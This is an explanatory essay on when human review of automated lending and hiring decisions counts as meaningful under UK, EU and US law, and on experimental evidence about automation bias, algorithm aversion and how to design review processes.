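For most lending, this lifts a ban that allowed some exceptions. A British lender that admits its refusals are automated can now continue, provided it offers the safeguards. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change is not retroactive, so the old Article 22 would still govern a refusal made in January 2026. The EU has not made the same change, as Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) noted in May.

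Article 22D could eventually matter more than the definition. A minister could use it to make the test stricter, for example by excluding reviewers who see only a score. The minister could also declare that a signature from a trained employee is enough, which would give the lender certainty but leave Ms A worse off.

Until a minister does either, organisations have the draft guidance from the ICO, which lists five things that the human should do or have:

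1. Assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome.
2. Be able to influence the outcome.
3. Have the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
4. Have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
5. Take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The second and third are similar, but a reviewer can have one without the other. If the lender's software sends refusal letters at midnight and the officer doesn't see the file until morning, the officer's authority comes too late to influence the decision. An employer can also grant discretion in a job description and take it away by penalising staff who depart from the score.

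The ICO says the criteria are not exhaustive and that reviewers should apply them to every decision about a person. It therefore does not accept that ad hoc spot checks make a whole process non-automated. If the lender refuses 20,000 people a year and an officer examines 5% of the refusals, the other 19,000 have no human involvement. Spot checks may still be a good way to find faults in the model, but they don't change the legal status of the unreviewed refusals.

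Typing in the applicant's data doesn't count either, and neither does designing the system, because the designers finish their work before anyone applies for a loan. The ICO also advises organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved. After the Uber ruling, a company would be unwise to treat that advice as optional, since without a record a diligent reviewer may be hard to tell from one who did nothing.

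The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is quite an easy case. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly arrived late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The manager understands what "late" means and can ask the employee about it. However, a loan officer who sees a 14% chance of default cannot check the figure against the application, because it depends on how thousands of earlier borrowers behaved. The ICO does warn that profiling can be hard for reviewers to explain or challenge.

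The ICO does not appear to have published a final version by October 2026, so the five criteria are still a draft interpretation of meaningful involvement, which the law already requires.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

Employers seem to have trouble recognising when they are making automated decisions. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired* (2026), and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without enough safeguards.

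Many of the employers had described their tools as decision support, according to Covington's lawyers at Inside Privacy, but the ICO's evidence suggested that the tools often made the decisions. Browne Jacobson, another law firm, warns employers not to assume that they are covered because a manager reviews a shortlist at some point. The shortlist leaves out the candidates whom the software rejected, so a manager could study every name on it and have no involvement in those rejections.

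The ICO also wants employers who use human review to apply it consistently to all candidates at the same stage. Employers therefore can't have a recruiter read the borderline applications while software rejects the lowest-scoring ones, unless they treat those rejections as automated and provide the safeguards. A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations On The Use Of Automated Decision-making* (2026) lists other failings, including employers' failure to assess the risks to candidates before processing their data.

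The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. Its executive summary gives no figure for how many got the law wrong, so we can't use the findings to estimate how common the mistake is among employers in general. But the ICO did find it among companies willing to discuss their hiring.

The findings also cast doubt on official figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely impact, cites a survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. Among large firms the figure was 10%. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that true automated decision-making is rare because humans remain involved.

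Its own recruitment report suggests another explanation, that some of those organisations have mislabelled automated decisions. The impact assessment cites a separate survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and the employers in the recruitment report might well have given similar answers.

Inconsistent definitions add to the confusion. The same assessment reports that 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involved automated decision-making in 2024, but only 2% were fully autonomous. For both figures to be right, "automated decision-making" must include decisions with some human involvement, which is not how the UK GDPR uses the idea.

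### Laws that require oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead requires providers, the companies that build high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Article 26 requires deployers such as the lender to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

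Neither article defines when a decision is automated. A lender cannot avoid these duties by adding a human, because the Act requires it to provide a capable one. Meeting the duties doesn't exempt the lender from the GDPR either. The AI Act doesn't generally require someone to review each decision, so a lender might comply by having trained staff supervise the scoring system and intervene in particular cases. If those staff never looked at Ms A's application, the decision to refuse it would still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

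In its consultation draft, the AP uses Article 14 of the AI Act to help interpret "human intervention" under the GDPR.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force less than a week earlier postponed them. They will now apply to credit scoring, recruitment and similar uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products with their own safety rules from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, EU lenders have no duty under the Act to give their loan officers the training and authority that Article 26 describes.

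### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement in binding rules. The rules apply to technology that replaces, or "substantially" replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions about jobs, housing, lending and a few other matters. Technology does not count as replacing human decision-making if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

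Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. If the technology falls under the rules, they must tell people about it before using it and explain its role on request. They must also let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business offers an appeal to a qualified human.

The rules would probably do little for a Californian in Ms A's position. They mention lending, but the privacy act they are based on exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy law already covers, including much of what consumer lenders collect from applicants. She would have to rely mainly on Regulation B. A separate California law of September 2026 concerns decisions to fire workers, so it wouldn't help her either.

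Colorado passed its AI law in 2024, then delayed and amended it before it took effect. The amended version, which applies from 1 January 2027, involves a human at a later stage by letting applicants ask for human review, in addition to the rights to see and correct data described earlier. The original version covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision, so a lender could not have avoided it just by having an officer sign the letter.

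Colorado's review, like any appeal, misses people who don't ask for it. But the reviewer at least starts with an applicant who may be able to point out the mistake, while an officer who signs 20,000 refusals in advance has to find any mistakes alone.

The rules that describe the human's role in most detail differ mainly in timing and in the information the person needs:

| Regime | Timing | Authority | Competence | Information |
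|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22, as regulators interpret it | While making the decision | To change the decision | Enough to change it on good grounds | All relevant data |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A, in the ICO's draft | Before the organisation applies the decision | Discretion to alter the decision | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The relevant data and factors behind the decision |
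| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is in use; not necessarily for each decision | To override the output or stop the system | Training, and awareness of automation bias | Enough to interpret the output and understand the system's limits |
| California's rules | While making the decision | To make or change the decision | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information |

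### Did Ms A's loan officer take part?

Ms A's officer had the power to approve her and signed off before the refusal went out. Suppose the officer saw only the score and a one-page summary, spent thirty seconds on them, and had never approved anyone below the cut-off.

Under the ICO's draft, the officer's review comes at the right time and the officer has formal authority, but the other criteria are harder to satisfy. The summary mentioned a default but didn't include the credit report, so the officer could not properly consider the data behind the decision. The lender's policy is to refuse everyone below the cut-off, and if the officer could depart from the score only by breaking that policy, the officer had no real authority, though a perfect record of following the cut-off wouldn't prove this.

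The refusal therefore probably counts as automated under UK law, so the lender owes Ms A the Article 22C safeguards. She can say that the default isn't hers and have someone with access to the credit report look at it.

The officer's involvement would probably count as meaningful if they had opened the report, considered Ms A's income and rent, and written two sentences explaining the refusal, even if they had overlooked the different date of birth. Ms A would then lose the Article 22C safeguards, although the decision would be just as wrong. She could still use her right to have inaccurate data corrected, but the lender would have no duty under Article 22C to reconsider the loan.

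In the EU, the thirty-second review would almost certainly fail as well. The lender would then need one of the exceptions to the ban, most likely the one for decisions necessary for a contract. It would be in the awkward position of arguing that automation was necessary when it already employed someone to sign the refusals. If the exception applied, Ms A could ask for human intervention and contest the result, much as in Britain.

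In the EU, under SCHUFA, an outside agency's score could itself be the automated decision if the lender refused almost everyone who scored badly, however carefully the officer read the files. Unlike the ICO's criteria, which depend on what the reviewer did, the SCHUFA test depends on how strongly the score predicts the lender's decision.

### Why add a token human?

A firm that wants to avoid the safeguards for fully automated decisions can have an employee approve each score before the letter goes out, call the system "decision support", and give the employee too little time to disagree. The process looks more humane to the applicant than a fully automated one, but unless someone challenges the label, it gives her fewer rights.

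A lender that spends thirty seconds on each of 20,000 refusals a year needs about 167 hours of staff time, while half an hour on each takes 10,000 hours, or about six full-time officers. It would be unsurprising if a manager who has to include a human in the process chose the thirty-second review.

But a British lender can also admit that its refusals are automated. If 2% of the people it refuses ask for human intervention, it has 400 cases to review. At half an hour each, these take 200 hours, only slightly more than the token signatures take, and the officer spends that time on people who think something is wrong. This may be quite cheap even though the lender also has to pay for notices and a working complaints process, and the cost rises with the number of people who complain.

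This is perhaps the best argument for Britain's change. When automated decisions are banned unless an exception applies, a firm that admits to making them may be admitting to a breach, as Uber's fine shows. A firm has less to gain by pretending that a human took part if the law allows automated decisions with safeguards. But the change also makes it easier to remove officers who did read the files, and a right to ask for a human is less useful to people who don't know that anything went wrong.

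Legislators could instead base the safeguards on the effect of the decision, whether or not a human took part. Regulation B does this for the duty to give reasons, and Article 86 of the AI Act will do something similar for explanations. Ms A could then contest her refusal whoever made it, and the lender would gain nothing from a token signature. Firms would object to reopening decisions that a competent person had already considered properly, and this could be a real burden for small firms that make every decision by hand. The law could limit the duty to decisions in which a score played a substantial part. Someone would still have to judge how much the score mattered, but a lender could no longer settle the question by pointing to a signature.

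## Does human review catch wrong decisions?

Even a review that counts as meaningful in law can miss a mistake like the one in Ms A's file. In experiments, people who review AI recommendations catch some errors, approve others, and overturn some correct recommendations. Whether their review reduces the number of wrong decisions depends on how often they do each of these and how often the system was wrong.

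### Reviewers who follow bad advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the US to screen CVs for 16 occupations. The participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similarly good work histories. The fifth was unqualified, to catch participants who weren't paying attention. Anyone who rejected the fifth had to choose either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or the reverse.

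Without AI advice, participants filling well-paid jobs favoured white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, based on how real language models rank CVs, it favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Even people who rated the advice as poor followed it to some extent.

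The participants came from an online panel, not from professional recruiting, and nobody's job depended on their choices. They also had little reason to disagree with the AI, because the candidates were about equally good and accepting every recommendation never meant hiring a worse person. The discrimination only showed up across many choices. A loan officer who reviews one refusal at a time has the same difficulty and might find nothing wrong with any of them, even if the model refuses twice as many Black applicants as white ones.

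Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Relying on the machine is partly sensible. If a check takes ten minutes and one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer has to spend nearly 17 hours checking for every error to be found. People also get worse at spotting things when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target, much as airport screeners do. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

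Medical experiments can test automation bias more directly because the researchers know the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that gave some physicians AI advice containing errors and others error-free AI advice. All the physicians had training in AI and were free to ignore the advice. The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx reports that diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the group given error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower in the other group. Because both groups had AI advice, the gap measures the harm done by wrong advice, not the effect of exposure to AI, as the newsletter claims.

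Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

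Explaining the AI's output doesn't reliably help reviewers catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes its writers' own experiment, in which participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even when given an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

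### Reviewers who reject good advice

The largest experiment on lending found almost the opposite problem. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. For the lending task, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, which became 300, and chose how much to return. For the hiring task, they did as many sums as they could in five minutes. The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, knowing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants did.

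A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals chose the applicant whom the AI most strongly recommended only about 55% of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50%. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and rated the two as equally fair. Nor did the advice improve their choices:

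| Average result per chosen applicant | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: units repaid, professionals' choices | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Lending: units repaid, AI's recommendations | – | 115 | 120 |
| Hiring: sums completed, professionals' choices | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Hiring: sums completed, AI's recommendations | – | 61 | 65 |

The professionals without AI did no better than if they had picked applicants at random. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter account of the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The AI's advantage may be smaller than it looks, though, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people whom the professionals were choosing between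 and didn't keep a separate group for testing.

It is hard to say why the American participants followed the AI so closely when the European professionals mostly ignored it. The professionals had money at stake and relevant experience, and they had just stated their own preferences. They also saw a grade for each characteristic, so they could choose which parts of the advice to accept. Given this difference, a single figure is unlikely to describe how often reviewers follow AI, and a lender would have to measure the rate among its own officers.

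### Overrides that bring in the reviewer's own bias

Although the European professionals seldom followed the AI, it still influenced them. Those who saw the generic AI's grades chose Italians less often. The effect on gender bias is less clear. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women, and with the fair AI this preference disappeared. According to the shorter account, the generic AI led the professionals to discriminate against women, but in the full report this appears mainly among the men.

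The German and Italian professionals also tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The more strongly people had said they preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose them, and this was about equally true with either AI or with none. So the fair AI didn't stop reviewers from acting on their preferences, but it also didn't strengthen the effect of those preferences, as some researchers had feared it would.

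Suppose the lender's model treats men and women alike and refuses 2,000 of each. If an officer overturns 10% of the men's refusals and 5% of the women's, 1,800 men and 1,900 women remain refused. The officer may have a plausible reason for every override, such as a steady job or a good explanation for a missed payment. An audit of the model would not find this difference between the sexes, because it comes from the review.

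In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A loan officer whose employer wants fewer defaults may therefore let a refusal stand even if she notices it is biased.

Review can also work quite well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect see a computer-generated risk score before they decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

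These workers were making real decisions, so the study is more realistic than most experiments. They also had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. Ms A's officer had only a one-page summary drawn from the same file as her score, so the mixed-up default appeared in both.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks all of them. She catches 60% of the wrong decisions, but she also overturns 2% of the correct ones. Let N be the number of cases, E the number the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that she catches, and f the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. The number of wrong decisions after her review is

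W = (1 − c)E + f(N − E)

| System errors | Errors she misses | Mistakes she adds | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 32 | 13 | 19 | 32 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

She removes almost half the errors when the system makes 100, but more than doubles them when it makes only 10. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the system's error rate is above

f/(c + f) = 0.02/0.62

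or about 3.2%. A reviewer who was useful when the lender bought its model can therefore start to do harm after the supplier improves it, although she works just as carefully as before. The example is also rather generous to her, because it assumes she still catches 60% of the errors when they become rare.

The lender's model is wrong about 5% of applicants, which is above the threshold, but an officer can't foresee most of those errors. She can find mistakes in an applicant's file. Suppose 40 of the lender's 20,000 refusals a year are based on another person's record. At the same rates, the officer would correct 24 of them and approve about 400 other people who should be refused under the lender's policy.

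That looks like a bad trade if all mistakes are equally serious, as the formula assumes. But a lender that cares mainly about refusals it can't defend might accept it. The 400 approvals might cost the lender money and leave some borrowers with debt they can't afford, but the borrowers are unlikely to ask why they were approved. In other settings, overturning a correct decision does more harm than leaving a wrong one in place. If it does five times as much, the threshold rises from 3.2% to 14.3%, and review does more harm than good even when the system makes 100 errors.

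*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts needed to calculate these rates for real people. In the experiment, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries were given 16 multiple-choice questions each. They answered each question alone, then saw an answer with citations from an AI assistant called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

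The physicians clearly did better with CORA's help, but their final answers were less accurate than CORA's own. The counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. If we treat the physicians as its reviewers, they caught 31 of its 92 errors, about 34%, but gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA had right, about 10%. Wrong answers therefore rose from 92 to 128. At those rates, review would reduce errors only if the system were wrong in more than about 24% of cases. Results from written exam questions may understate what physicians can add, since with a real patient they can ask questions and look at the skin.

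The citations helped physicians accept good advice but also made bad advice more persuasive. When CORA was wrong and physicians were initially right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the pattern matters for Ms A because the default on her file appears to support her score.

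### Why low harm rates can mislead

Some studies report very little harm from automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists lost accuracy by adopting wrong AI advice in only 12 observations (0.2%). Accuracy improved more often than it fell.

The result was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which experts estimated whether the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. This corrected 29 wrong answers but made 38 right ones wrong (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure didn't make such mistakes more frequent, but seemed to make them larger.

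Percentages like these combine how often the AI was wrong with how often people followed it when it was. CORA's wrong answers led physicians to abandon a correct answer in 17 of 736 cases, or 2.3%. But in only 48 of those cases did a physician have a correct answer and get a wrong one from CORA, and physicians abandoned the correct answer in 35% of them. A lender that reports harm from automation bias in 0.2% of its cases may have alert officers, or its model may rarely be wrong.

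Outside an experiment, it can be hard to tell which decisions were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that human overseers under the EU AI Act have to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that people may disagree about what a fair hiring decision would have been. A low override rate alone doesn't prove that automation bias affected a decision, and the paper describes expert testimony as the only workable way to prove it for now.

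### Why better AI can make review less useful

The physicians' results fit a wider pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, of 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. Measured against that same baseline, the combination did worse on tasks that involved making decisions and better on tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to do better than the baseline when people were better than the AI, and worse when the AI was better.

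Those experiments predate current models, but newer medical trials haven't clearly reversed the result. *AI Consilium* describes three randomised trials of physicians published between 2024 and 2026. Physicians performed better with AI assistance in the two later trials, but physicians with AI didn't reliably outperform AI alone in any of the three.

This may be partly because people try less hard when the AI is good. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) summarises an experiment on "falling asleep at the wheel" among recruiters. Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality one they did worse than inexperienced colleagues. A lender might therefore lose some of the benefit of a better model because its officers stop checking it.

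A lender may still have reason to review decisions after its model outperforms its officers on average. Ms A's model may predict defaults far better than any human could, but a clerk with no training in credit could still see that two dates of birth don't match. The meta-analysis compares overall accuracy, so it provides little evidence about whether people can catch a narrow class of mistakes that the model cannot detect.

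### Do review requirements protect flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Many of them allow an agency to use a controversial algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies call for, so the condition gives little protection but makes the algorithm look acceptable. An agency can then adopt a tool it should have rejected or repaired, and if the tool causes harm, the agency can say that a human had the final word.

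In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to the phrase "human in the loop". They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for talk of human involvement that makes a system look good without disclosing its weaknesses. Engineers originally spoke of a loop in machines such as remotely operated robots, where sensors send information to an operator, whose commands go back to the machine. A loan officer who signs a refusal usually isn't in such a loop, because she doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid, and her decision may never reach the people who maintain the model.

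The law can encourage the practice by applying some safeguards only to solely automated decisions. *Humanwashing* gives another example, the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which has since been withdrawn. The directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving suppliers a similar incentive.

Green's claim about what people can do is probably too strong. The call workers in Allegheny County did resist wrong scores, and a reviewer who catches a third of the errors may help if the system makes many of them and she rarely overturns a correct decision. His argument also depends on what would happen without the review requirement. The requirement does harm if it keeps in use an algorithm the agency would otherwise drop, but a weak reviewer may still be an improvement if the agency would otherwise run the algorithm with no review. The incentive for humanwashing is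 clear, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is. *Humanwashing* proposes surveying reviewers and observing their daily work.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator who had only limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

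In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers properly or guard against complacency. Uber had designed a job that required her to watch a machine that was nearly always right, and people predictably fail at that.

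Decisions on paper can produce the same result less visibly. An officer who catches 60% of the lender's 40 mixed-up files still signs the other 16. The lender can then name her as the employee who approved those refusals, although the lender decided how many files she had to review, how long she could spend on them and what appeared in the summary. The naviHealth case managers had even less freedom to disagree, if former employees are right that they could lose their jobs for straying too far from nH Predict's estimates.

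An officer who has the credit report, enough time and the authority to act is still at fault if she doesn't look at the report. But before blaming an officer for a missed error, the lender should ask what share of errors a competent person would have caught under the same conditions. If that share is 60%, a missed error isn't by itself evidence of negligence.

### What error rates leave out

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, connects human oversight with non-discrimination and also discusses fairness as accountability and as empathy. Someone who may lose a home, a job or a child has an interest in being heard by a person who can understand what that means. Being heard may not make the decision more accurate, but many people would consider it better treatment. A human who has to give reasons can also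 answer questions about them, apologise, and face consequences for acting in bad faith.

This is a good reply to anyone who would abolish review because it lowers average accuracy. Court practice also gives it some support. Defendants may speak before sentencing, and few people would drop that rule if a study showed it made sentences slightly less consistent.

But the reply supports only review that serves those purposes. Ms A never spoke to the officer who signed her letter and didn't know the officer's name. The officer spent thirty seconds on a one-page summary, which gave her no hearing, and could not have explained the score if she had asked. An appeal would at least give her a hearing, and it may also do better on accuracy. People who appeal are probably more likely than average to have been wrongly refused, so the error rate among their cases can be above the 3.2% threshold even when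 the rate among all refusals is below it.

Dignity and accuracy can still conflict. A public body might decide that nobody should lose a benefit without talking to a person, even if its staff make a few more mistakes than the software would. That is a legitimate choice, but claimants bear the consequences of the extra mistakes, so the body should estimate how many there will be before it decides. It also shouldn't tell the public that the purpose of the review is to catch errors.

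## How can review be arranged so that it has an effect?

A reviewer does the most good when errors are common among the cases she sees, when she can notice something the system missed, and when she can still change the result. A lender can make these conditions more likely by choosing where in the process its people act.

### Where people can act

| Where people act | What happens at the lender | When it suits | What it misses |
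|---|---|---|---|
| Before every decision | An officer reads each file before a refusal goes out | Few cases, grave or irreversible results, time to wait | Errors that a tired reviewer approves |
| On exceptions | Software passes unusual files to an officer and refuses the rest | Many cases, and errors that leave a visible sign | Errors that nobody thought to flag |
| On samples | An officer re-examines refusals picked at random | Many similar cases, and mistakes that are cheap to repair | Most individual errors |
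| At appeal | An officer looks again when an applicant complains | Reversible decisions that people notice and understand | People who don't complain |
| On the system's limits | Managers fix what the software may do and when it must stop | Decisions too fast or too numerous to read | Harm within the limits |

A court that might take a child from her parents should hear every case before doing so, because the family can't get the lost months back. But if a bank waits for an employee to review a suspected fraud, the money may be gone. The ICO says in its draft guidance that an automatic freeze on someone's account can still be a significant decision, since it affects their finances and may have knock-on effects. The bank could freeze the account at once and have someone review it within the hour, before a rent payment fails and the freeze becomes harder to undo.

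Sorting cases by consequence is risky when the firm knows little about the people affected. A £500 loan may be trivial to one applicant but pay for the car repair that another needs to stay in work. The ICO therefore tells organisations to apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently identify the people a decision will significantly affect.

Reviewers can be much more useful when they read only flagged exceptions. Suppose the lender's software flags every refusal where the name on the credit record matches but the date of birth or address doesn't. It flags 600 files a year, including 36 of the 40 refusals based on another person's record. The error rate is 6% among flagged files, compared with 0.2% among all refusals. An officer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct refusals would fix about 22 errors and wrongly overturn about 11 refusals in the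 flagged files. If she read all 20,000 files, she would fix 24 errors and wrongly overturn about 400 refusals.

Random samples are better for finding out that a problem exists. If an officer re-examines 5% of refusals, each mixed-up file has a 95% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that at least one of the 40 lands in it is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

If she catches only 60% of the errors in the sample, the chance that she finds at least one falls to about 70%. Either way, she can expect to correct only one or two of the 40. The sample is useful if the lender then searches for the other errors.

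### How many cases a reviewer can handle

In an opinion piece for Business Today, a partner at KPMG in India warns that a team used to reviewing 50 decisions a day may soon face 500, and that review can then become approval without anyone deciding that it should. A reviewer working eight hours without a break has 9.6 minutes per case if there are 50, and 58 seconds if there are 500. If she needs three minutes to open a credit report and compare it with the application, she can check at most 160 applications a day. With 500 cases, she would have to sign off on at least 340 without this check.

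The lender refuses about 80 people per working day, so a single officer has six minutes for each. That is enough time to confirm that the records belong to the applicant, but a full half-hour review of each refusal would take 40 hours a day. A manager with one officer would do better to ask her a narrow question she can answer in six minutes than to ask her to "review the decision".

When reviewers don't have time for everyone, they tend to decide for themselves whom to skip. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on recruitment, describes a manager who was trained to review every candidate's score. He concentrated on the candidates marked green, looked at some of the ambers and only glanced at the reds, who most needed a second look, before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated. It frequently saw evidence of similar behaviour, and employers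 with many applications could not consistently show how they had guarded against it.

### Getting a real second opinion

The lender could hide the score until the officer has recorded her own view, so that the score doesn't shape how she reads the file. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people chose ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

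Reviewers who form a view before seeing the AI's answer don't necessarily make better decisions. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022 and found that those who recorded a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. The dermatology physicians who used CORA had also answered alone first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 35% of the cases where CORA contradicted it. Deciding first also makes no difference if the officer's only evidence is a summary of the same wrong record, so she needs the credit report itself, with the score hidden.

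Another remedy is to require written reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for overriding it. If agreement takes one click and an override takes a page of explanation, an officer with a long queue will be tempted to agree. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that operators justify decisions in their own words, but it is a perspective piece and reports no trial. Some indirect evidence comes from an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, in which students doing a simulated flying task showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. However, accountability is not the same as filling in a box, and officers soon learn to paste a stock sentence or have a chatbot write one. The lender could ask officers for a fact that the score doesn't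 contain, such as the date of birth on the credit report.

Planted errors keep reviewers in practice and show how many errors the reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets once the targets became rare again. The KPMG partner suggests libraries of cases with planted errors for practice away from live work. A lender that puts such cases in the live queue must make sure no letter about them goes to a real applicant.

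Planted errors also let the lender estimate how many real ones its officers miss. Suppose they find 30 of 50 planted mix-ups, a catch rate of 60%, and 24 real ones. The estimated number of real mix-ups is then

24 / 0.6 = 40

so about 16 have slipped through. With only 50 planted files the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, which puts the total between about 32 and 52. The estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, which seems likely when a busy manager invents them.

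Audits of agreements look for errors in decisions that nobody questioned. Supervisors tend to examine overrides because the officer departed from the recommendation, but nothing marks out a wrong agreement. A second officer could decide 200 signed refusals afresh, without seeing the score or the first officer's answer. If she would reverse six, the rate is 3%, or 600 refusals a year, though with a sample this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 1,300. Two careful people can disagree about a borderline file, so a third should review the six before the lender calls them errors.

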